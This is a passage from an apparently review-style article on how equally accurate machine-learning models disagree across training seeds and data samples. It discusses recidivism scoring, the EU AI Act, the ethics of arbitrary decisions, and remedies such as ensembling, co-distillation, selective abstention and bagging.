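The agreement was much higher than the models' accuracy guarantees. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. For a large set of models with average error $L$, the average disagreement is therefore at most about

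$$\frac{2L(1-L)K}{K-1}$$

With 78 models that are each wrong for 35% of people, roughly the error rate here, the limit is 46%. The measured 9% was far lower because the models mostly made the same mistakes. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped keep it low, such as requiring every model to have similar error rates for different groups and never to raise a person's score for progress in rehabilitation.

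They propose giving people on whom the models disagree the lowest score from any model, based on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt.

| Method | Accuracy | People who did not reoffend but got a "will reoffend" prediction | People who reoffended but got a "will not reoffend" prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| One scoring model, average of ten | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
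| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with a single scoring model, the lowest-score rule wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as future reoffenders but missed about 80 more who did reoffend. The comparison isn't exact, because the single models did not have to meet the requirement about group error rates. The rule also had an advantage in these data. Most people do not reoffend, but the training data left out everyone released after 2014 who had not reoffended, because five years had not yet passed. This probably made the models overestimate risk.

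The rule gives each prisoner a reason that a lawyer could defend, but the result still depends on how many models the researchers happened to find. Adding a model to the set can lower a person's score but never raise it.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and what researchers propose

The European Union's AI Act treats tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, education and medicine. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that developers of such systems should report how much similar models disagree about each person. Their argument is based partly on the law and is partly their own proposal.

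| | What the Act requires | What the researchers propose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers ("providers") | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Document overall accuracy and accuracy for specific persons. Where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for specific persons. | Train a set of similarly accurate models and give users a tool that shows how many of them disagree about any person. |
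| Organisations that use the system ("deployers") | Use the system as the developer intended, with relevant and representative input data. | Check the level of disagreement for each person and involve a human when it is high. |

The Act doesn't define accuracy precisely or require developers to train several models. The provisions on specific persons also mention groups of persons, so a developer might try to satisfy them with separate accuracy figures for groups such as women and men. Frohnapfel and colleagues present their method as one possible way to comply, and acknowledge that their advice to deployers goes beyond current duties. Technical standards still have to specify how developers should measure performance.

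Disagreement among models is also an imperfect measure of accuracy for one person, because the models can all agree and still be wrong. Since the researchers recommend varying the training data as well as the seed, a rejected applicant could not conclude from high disagreement that the seed was responsible.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When the researchers wrote, most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

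### The case for calling the variation harmless

When Jordan first posted the study of repeated training runs in 2023, its title called the variation between runs "harmless and inevitable". The variation is harmless in that all the runs are about equally accurate on new data, and inevitable in that single runs must differ if the votes of many runs are calibrated. The later version has a neutral title and lists exceptions for unstable training and for test data that differ from the training data. Such differences are common in medicine, for example when a hospital buys a new type of camera.

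There is a further argument for harmlessness that concerns the patients themselves. Suppose that treatment brings a benefit $B$ to a patient who would otherwise fall ill and imposes a cost $C$ on one who would not. For a patient with true risk $p$, the expected gain from treatment is

$$pB - (1-p)C = (B+C)(p-\tau), \qquad \tau = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Treatment is worthwhile if the risk is above the threshold $\tau$, which is 7% when $B = 93$ and $C = 7$. The average loss from withholding treatment is then 1 unit for a patient with an 8% risk and 23 units for a patient with a 30% risk. In the simulation by Miller and Blume, new seeds mostly changed decisions for patients near the threshold, for whom treating and not treating are about equally good.

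This argument works best when the benefit and the harm fall on the same person. When parole is denied, the prisoner loses months or years of freedom, while other people benefit if a crime is prevented. At the threshold, the harm and the benefit may balance for society as a whole, but not for the prisoner. Singh and Castillo make a related distinction by limiting their lowest-score rule to punitive decisions, in which an overestimate of risk harms the person assessed.

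Variation between seeds is avoidable for at least some models, even though *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally good models, also calls arbitrariness an unavoidable result of learning from data. Logistic regression with an exact solver had no variation between seeds, but its estimates still changed with a new sample of patients. Even if no developer can avoid the variation, an organisation can still choose how to treat the people it affects.

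### What reason can the person be given?

In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) consider someone who is refused a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. The lender can't defend the refusal by saying it used the most accurate model, because the other model was just as accurate. Black et al. call this a "crisis in justifiability".

They distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. A choice is random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance, as when a city holds a lottery for public housing among equally needy families. It is arbitrary if nobody considered it, or perhaps even knew there was a choice. By this definition, most seeds are arbitrary. For example, an engineer who leaves the seed at 42 when training a loan model hasn't decided to leave borderline applicants' results to chance.

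One reply is that nobody has a right to the model that favours them. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kim, who makes this point about employers that choose whichever accurate model is fairest to different groups. An applicant who loses a job as a result can't claim that another model was the correct one, but can still ask why the employer chose this one. Kim's employer can answer that it chose the model for its fairness, whereas a lender that kept the first seed it tried has no reason to give.

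Black and colleagues therefore want developers to state and justify further criteria, such as fairness or ease of explanation, before they choose a model. This would give more people a reason for their result, but probably not everyone. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites evidence that extra criteria still leave many equally good versions of a large neural network. Cooper and colleagues instead want the training process to produce less variable predictions or to withhold the least consistent ones.

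*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that arbitrariness is morally wrong only in special circumstances, not in itself. One such circumstance is when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms built from the same data, because an arbitrary rejection can then shut a person out of all of them. According to Black and colleagues, many legal scholars disagree and want protections against arbitrary decisions even when only one organisation uses the algorithm.

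If Creel and Hellman are right, differences between seeds can even help people. Suppose 30% of training runs would reject a certain loan applicant. If five lenders use the same trained copy, the applicant has a 30% chance of being rejected by all five. If each lender trains its own copy with its own seed, that chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Separate copies barely help an applicant whom nearly every run rejects, even if the runs all share the same mistake. For the same reason, different algorithms built from the same data can also be a problem.

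### Fixing the seed, and cases that stay uncertain

A developer could announce one seed in advance and always use it. Anyone could then check how it trained the model, and the developer could not keep retraining until it got a model that rejected a particular person or group. But the borderline applicant's result would depend on the seed as much as before.

A fixed seed also doesn't resolve Zech and colleagues' objection to an algorithm that treats identical patients differently. A single trained copy already gives identical X-rays the same score, apart from small computing effects. Differences arise when two hospitals train their own copies or when one hospital updates its model. Sharing one copy would remove the differences between hospitals, but if that copy were wrong about a patient, a second hospital would repeat the mistake.

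Some cases are uncertain under any model, so another reply is that the seed only affects results that the evidence can't determine. But disagreement between runs is a poor way to find such cases. Logistic regression with an exact solver gives the same answer for every seed, even for a patient whose true risk is 50%. In the artificial data that Frohnapfel and colleagues created, models trained on one fixed dataset largely agreed even where both labels were equally likely.

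Disagreement can also come from too little data rather than from real uncertainty about the outcome. When Miller and Blume increased the training sample from 500 to 5,000 patients, the range of the two-layer network's estimates across new samples shrank from 49 points to 15, although the patients' true risks had not changed. In such cases, more data or another medical test may give a better reason for the decision. If the outcome is close to 50/50, an organisation can say so and apply a rule announced in advance, such as a lottery or a decision in the person's favour.

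Experts can be inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of abdominal and pelvic scans 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time. Those figures come from a different task, so they don't show whether doctors or networks are more consistent. But a radiologist can point to what they saw in the scan, and the patient or another doctor can question it.

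## What reduces prediction instability, and at what cost?

Averaging the predictions of several networks is the most dependable way to reduce churn between training runs, but it requires more computation during training, prediction or both. On CIFAR-10, averaging five networks cut churn from 10.7% to 4.1%. Other methods need less computation and achieve part of that reduction with one or two networks. Some systems give no answer in close cases. A method that works well when only the seed changes may help little when the training data change too.

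Fixing every seed makes a run repeatable, but its predictions on borderline inputs remain just as arbitrary. When predictions change because an image is shifted, the most direct remedy is a network designed to be insensitive to shifts.

### Why averaging works

The probability that run $s$ gives to a class for input $x$ can be split into two parts:

$$p_s(x) = \bar{p}(x) + e_s(x)$$

Here $\bar{p}(x)$ is the average over all possible seeds and $e_s(x)$ is the deviation caused by seed $s$. Averaging $N$ independent runs leaves $\bar{p}(x)$ unchanged and divides the variance of $e_s(x)$ by $N$.

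Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "cat" or "dog", and its probability for "cat" averages 0.55 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, two single runs disagree about the label 43% of the time. Two ensembles that each average four networks disagree 27% of the time, and with 20 networks each, they disagree 2.5% of the time. But if the mean probability is exactly 0.50, two ensembles disagree half the time, however many networks they average.

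If examples are spread evenly around the decision boundary, churn should fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of networks, so halving churn takes about four times as many networks. Summers and Dinneen's results for a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 are close to this, though churn fell slightly faster.

| Method | Training cost | Predictions averaged per image | Churn | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
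|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1× | 1 | 10.7% | 0.26 |
| Two networks | 2× | 2 | 6.9% | 0.19 |
| Five networks | 5× | 5 | 4.1% | 0.12 |
| Twenty networks | 20× | 20 | 2.0% | 0.11 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1× | 5 | 6.1% | 0.19 |
| Mirroring | 1× | 2 | 8.2% | 0.24 |
| Mirroring and cropping | 1× | 162 | 6.9% | 0.19 |
| Snapshots and mirroring | 1× | 10 | 5.0% | 0.15 |
| Snapshots, mirroring and cropping | 1× | 810 | 4.6% | 0.16 |

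Even with 20 networks in each, two ensembles gave different labels to about 200 of the 10,000 test images.

### Several predictions from one training run

The methods in the last five rows of the table need only one training run. A snapshot ensemble saves several copies of a network during training and averages their predictions. The program saves a copy each time the learning rate falls to zero, then sharply raises the rate so that the weights move away from that copy before the next one is saved. Summers and Dinneen saved five copies in their usual 500 epochs. Averaging these copies reduced churn more than averaging two independently trained networks but less than averaging five, probably because each copy continues from the last.

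Test-time augmentation averages one network's predictions over altered copies of the same image. For CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen used all 81 crop positions possible in training, each with its mirror image. Networks trained with different seeds differ partly in how they respond to an object's exact position, and averaging over positions removes that part of the difference. It can't remove differences that are the same at every position, so extra copies soon add little. Without mirroring, 25 crops reduced churn to 9.2% and 81 crops reduced it to 8.8%.

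Cropping adds little benefit to a snapshot ensemble. Adding only mirror images reduced churn to 5.0% with ten predictions per image. Adding crops as well reduced it by only another 0.4 points and took 81 times as much computation, which must be repeated for every image the system processes.

How much each method helps depends on the task. With an 18-layer network on ImageNet, snapshots cut churn from 20.7% to 14.4%, but averaging over 18 mirrored and cropped copies cut it only to 18.2%. On handwritten digits, snapshots made almost no difference, while cropping reduced churn from 0.56% to 0.38%. In a small language model, snapshots lowered churn from 17.4% to 13.7% but made the model slightly worse at predicting the next word.

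### Training two networks to agree

Co-distillation avoids the extra cost at prediction time by training two networks together and keeping one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues adapted it from a method that Anil and colleagues had published in 2018:

1. Create two networks with different starting weights.
2. Give both the same training examples and compute each network's class probabilities.
3. Add up the two networks' ordinary losses and a penalty for the difference between their probabilities.
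4. Update both networks to reduce this total, and strengthen the penalty gradually early in training.
5. At the end, keep either network and discard the other.

The total loss on $n$ training examples is

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{KL}(f_1(x_i)\,\|\,f_2(x_i)) + \text{KL}(f_2(x_i)\,\|\,f_1(x_i))\right]$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the networks' weights, $f_1$ and $f_2$ give their probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

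The idea comes from the lemma that two networks can disagree only if the distance between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their confidence gaps. The penalty directly reduces this distance between the two networks trained together. But users care about churn between the network they keep and one from a later, separate training run, which the lemma doesn't cover. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure ten times and compared the networks they kept.

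| Method | Training cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet churn | ImageNet calibration error (points) | CIFAR-100 churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 76.0% | 15.2% | 3.7 | 26.8% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 76.4% | 14.9% | 6.2 | 26.6% |
| Distilling a two-network ensemble | 3× | 75.8% | 12.9% | 2.1 | 18.9% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 76.7% | 11.5% | 2.4 | 17.7% |
| Co-distillation and entropy penalty | 2× | 76.6% | 11.1% | 3.9 | 17.1% |

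Distilling an ensemble means training two networks, then training a third to reproduce their average probabilities. Like co-distillation, it leaves only one network to run, but it took more computation to train and reduced churn less.

Co-distillation made the networks agree more, but much of the new agreement was on wrong answers. On ImageNet, churn fell by 3.8 percentage points, while the error rate fell by only 0.7. When one network mislabeled a photograph, the chance that a second network gave it a different label fell from 44.8% to 32.4%. The share of all photographs that both networks mislabeled in the same way therefore rose from about 13.3% to 15.7%. The added agreement still helps an engineer who wants updates to change as few predictions as possible, but it is less helpful to someone who uses disagreement to find errors.

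### Rewarding confident predictions

The same lemma suggests a second approach, which is to widen the confidence gaps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues added a penalty on entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over several classes:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(w) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(f(x_i))$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The networks became more confident, but churn on ImageNet fell by only 0.3 points. Confidence can rise without changing any labels. For example, two networks that predicted "cat" and "dog" with 51% confidence might then predict the same labels with 80% confidence and still disagree.

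The penalty also raised calibration error on ImageNet from 3.7 to 6.2 points, whereas co-distillation lowered it to 2.4. Calibration error, shown in the table, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. Anil and colleagues' older version of co-distillation reduced churn almost as much as the new one, to 11.6%, but its calibration error was 12.0 points.

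### Leaving close cases undecided

An ensemble can also abstain when its members are too evenly split. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) count the votes of $n$ separately trained networks and test whether the leading class's advantage over the runner-up could be due to chance. The test computes the probability of a split at least this uneven if each vote were equally likely to go to either class. The ensemble returns the leading label if that probability is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, and otherwise abstains.

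With ten networks and $\alpha = 0.05$, the ensemble returns a prediction on a 9–1 vote, because a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 2% if both classes are equally likely. It abstains on an 8–2 vote, where the probability is about 11%. With five networks, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25%, so the ensemble always abstains, as it did in the experiments.

The guarantee concerns the label that most networks would choose if one could train endlessly many. For any input, the probability that the ensemble gives some other label is at most $\alpha$. When two selective ensembles contradict each other, at least one must have departed from that majority label, so this happens at most $2\alpha$ of the time. If an abstention also counts as a different response, the limit on average disagreement is

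$$2(\alpha + \beta)$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the average abstention rate. With both at 5%, the limit is 20%, which is too loose to say much about practice. The measured results were far better. Across seven datasets, Black and colleagues found no test case on which two selective ensembles gave conflicting labels.

| Dataset | Ambiguity among single networks | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks |
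|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Colon tissue | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

On the German credit dataset, which has only 800 cases, the ten-network ensemble gave more consistent predictions but left 29% of cases undecided. It was right on about 81% of the cases it answered, while single networks were right about 73% of the time. Whether that counts as a success depends on who handles the undecided cases and how well.

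Black and colleagues found that explanations were unstable too. On the German credit data, two networks shared an average of fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a decision. Ordinary ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on key measures. This agreement matters if a lender has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

### Weight averaging and other changes to training

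Averaging the weights of one network during training adds almost no computation. Madhyastha and Jain (2019) report the best-known result, a 72% improvement in stability, in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They updated a running average of a text classifier's weights after every batch and replaced the weights with that average at the end of each epoch.

The 72% figure is the average reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy across ten seeds for Madhyastha and Jain's convolutional networks, not a reduction in churn. For their recurrent networks, the reported standard deviations imply a reduction of about 55%. The largest reduction, 89%, came on a set of diabetes records where average accuracy also fell from 87.4% to 85.9%. Individual scores also varied less between seeds, but Madhyastha and Jain did not report how many labels changed.

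Summers and Dinneen tried to reproduce the benefit on CIFAR-10. The original method did not reach reasonable accuracy because its updates shrank too quickly. A modified version trained successfully, but its results varied as much as before. The method therefore can't be assumed to carry over to other settings, though this doesn't refute the result for text, since they used images and a different kind of network.

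Churn stayed between 10.7% and 11.4% whether they trained for 50 epochs or 2,000. Changing the optimisation method or capping the size of updates also had no effect on stability. Churn did fall from 10.7% to 3.8% when every layer was eight times as wide, but possibly only because the wider networks were more accurate.

### How many models does a guarantee need?

Besides proving that bagging can make predictions between 0 and 1 stable across seeds, Williams and Schuler calculate how many models are enough. In their version of bagging, each model gets a random subset of the data and its own seed. To keep the chance of a difference of $\epsilon$ or more below $\delta$ for $k$ test cases at once, it is enough to average

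$$V \geq \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\left(4v^2 + \frac{2}{3}\epsilon\right)$$

models, where $v^2$ is the largest variance of a single model's prediction for any of the cases. This variance can never exceed 1/4, so a user can calculate a sufficient number before training anything. For one case with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the answer is 320 models. For 10,000 cases it is 1,302.

Williams and Schuler tested the first of these numbers on simulated data with a small neural network, 100 training cases and 1,000 seeds. Without bagging, 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions more than 0.1 apart. With 320 models in each average, no pair differed by that much, so a much smaller number of models would probably have been enough.

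A second procedure avoids this waste by adding models until the remaining variation is small enough. When used to estimate a treatment's average effect from simulated data on 100 people, it typically stopped after about 400 models and took 20 seconds on a laptop. A new seed then moved the estimate by more than one percentage point in about 1% of comparisons, compared with about 90% for a common method. Training hundreds of models is practical at this scale, but not for a large image network.

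### When the training data change too

Prastalo and Jablonka tested remedies on nine chemistry datasets. A laboratory might use a model trained on such data to decide which molecules to make. They retrained small networks on bootstrap samples. Two retrainings differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules, a rate called churn. The table shows churn on four of the datasets.

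| Method | Training cost | Enzyme inhibition | Heat stability | Liver injury | Mutation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1× | 16.1% | 21.8% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| MC dropout | 1× | 16.4% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
| Weight averaging | 1× | 15.6% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 15.1% |
| Five networks, same sample | 5× | 15.8% | 17.2% | 17.0% | 14.6% |
| Bagging, two networks | 2× | 13.4% | 16.0% | 12.8% | 11.2% |
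| Bagging, five networks | 5× | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Twin-bootstrap | 2× | 5.7% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 6.9% |

MC dropout averages 20 predictions from one network, with different internal units switched off each time. The weight averaging tested here used the weights from the second half of training, a gentler method than Madhyastha and Jain's. Neither method helped consistently, nor did an ordinary ensemble of five networks trained on the same sample. All three did reduce churn in the heat-stability task, so they can help against changes in the data.

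The reason is that a prediction's variance has a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. Averaging $K$ networks trained on the same sample reduces only the second part, while bagging reduces both:

$$\text{same sample: } V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{bagging: } \frac{V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{seed}}}{K}$$

If the data contribute 10 units of variance and the seed contributes 2, an ensemble of five networks trained on the same sample reduces the total from 12 to 10.4, while bagging five networks reduces it to 2.4. The CIFAR-10 experiments kept the data fixed, so all the variance came from the seed, and ordinary ensembles appeared to work very well.

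The comparison overstates the benefit of bagging, though, because Prastalo and Jablonka drew every bootstrap sample from the same fixed pool of molecules. Five samples together contain more than 99% of the pool, so two bagged ensembles of five were trained on almost exactly the same molecules, while two ordinary ensembles shared only about 40% of the pool. If a laboratory collected an entirely new set of molecules, bagging would probably still help, but by less than the table shows.

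Prastalo and Jablonka's twin-bootstrap combines bagging with co-distillation. It trains two networks on different bootstrap samples, penalizes differences between their predicted probabilities on either network's current batch, and averages their predictions. On eight datasets not used for tuning, it beat two-network bagging in seven cases and five-network bagging in five.

Twin-bootstrap also stabilised rankings. On the mutation data, two ordinary retrainings produced almost completely different lists of the ten molecules most likely to test positive, with an average overlap of 0.03. Five-network bagging raised the overlap to 0.09, and twin-bootstrap raised it to 0.49.

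The penalty needs careful tuning. Prastalo and Jablonka chose its strength on the enzyme data and used the same value elsewhere. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average but by 7.1 points in the heat-stability task. The same value lowered a pretrained image network's accuracy by 26 points, and they had to make the penalty 30 times weaker. Bagging has no penalty strength to tune and worked with every type of network they tried.

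A laboratory that can't replace its model could train one extra copy on a new bootstrap sample and check the molecules on which the two copies differ most. The 30% of molecules with the largest differences accounted for 48% to 83% of the label changes seen across ten retrainings, depending on the dataset.

### Correcting models that disagree

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* takes a different approach, editing the predictions of conflicting models until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, started with 25 accurate models of several types, including logistic regression and neural networks. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, uses labelled examples kept out of training:

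1. Find two models whose predicted probabilities differ most on the labelled examples.
2. Collect the examples on which one model's probability is clearly higher than the other's.
3. Use the labels to find which of the two is less accurate on those examples.
4. Shift that model's predictions towards the true labels and the average of all the models.
5. If the shift makes the model more accurate there, apply it to new cases on which the same two models differ in the same direction, and repeat.

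The shift is

$$z = \lambda(\bar{y} - \bar{f}_k) + (1-\lambda)(\bar{f} - \bar{f}_k)$$

where $\bar{f}_k$ is the less accurate model's average prediction on the examples, $\bar{y}$ is the share with a positive label, $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction of all the models and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If these three averages are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60 and $\lambda$ is one half, the model's predictions fall by 0.15.

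Reconciliation reduced the share of predictions that differed by more than 0.05 between two models. The reduction ranged from 91% to nearly 100% across four datasets about income, reoffending, moving house and commuting. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher, in relative terms, than when the models were averaged.

Haghighat and colleagues tried two other corrections. Local patching adjusts a model's prediction for a new case if the model errs mostly in one direction on similar labelled cases. Used alone, it reduced disagreement by 19% to 40% but lowered accuracy on all four datasets, perhaps because it used only five similar cases for each prediction. Outlier correction changes training labels that the models confidently contradict and then retrains the models. It can fix labelling mistakes, but it could also change the correct label of a rare case that every model gets wrong.

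Near-zero disagreement here means that the 25 edited models agree with each other. Plain averaging also gives each person a single answer, but for averaging the study reports disagreement among the unedited models that go into the average. An applicant needs to know whether a second team, with its own models and labelled examples, would arrive at the same answer. The experiments don't test this because they don't compare two such reconciled sets of models.

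### What a careful report of results should include

Prastalo and Jablonka recommend publishing churn next to accuracy. For their enzyme data, one could report that ten networks, each trained on a different bootstrap sample of 968 molecules, had an average accuracy of 77.9%. Two of these networks typically differed by 1.8 percentage points in accuracy and gave different labels to 16.1% of the 242 test molecules. This example includes what changed between runs, the number of runs and the size of the test set because a churn figure is hard to interpret without all three.

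One division into training and test data isn't enough to measure churn. When Prastalo and Jablonka divided the same molecules in two other ways, churn was 12.5% and 18.1%. Average churn can also hide which predictions are unstable. When models predicted whether molecules can enter the brain, churn was 5.2% for molecules that can and 18.0% for those that can't, which were less common. Reporting churn separately for each class, and for right and wrong predictions, would show such differences.

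Researchers should measure churn on the complete system that people will use. For an ensemble, they should build the whole ensemble at least twice and compare the final predictions, because disagreement among its members is a poor measure of how often its final answer would change. If users act on probabilities or rankings, researchers should also measure changes in those. If the system can abstain, they should report the abstention rate and whether the accuracy figure counts abstentions as errors.

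Studies should report stability to altered inputs separately, stating the exact alteration and the share of labels it changed. They should also compare remedies on calibration and on the compute needed for training and prediction, because methods with similar churn can differ greatly on each. If studies published every run's prediction for every test example, readers could calculate stability measures that the studies left out.
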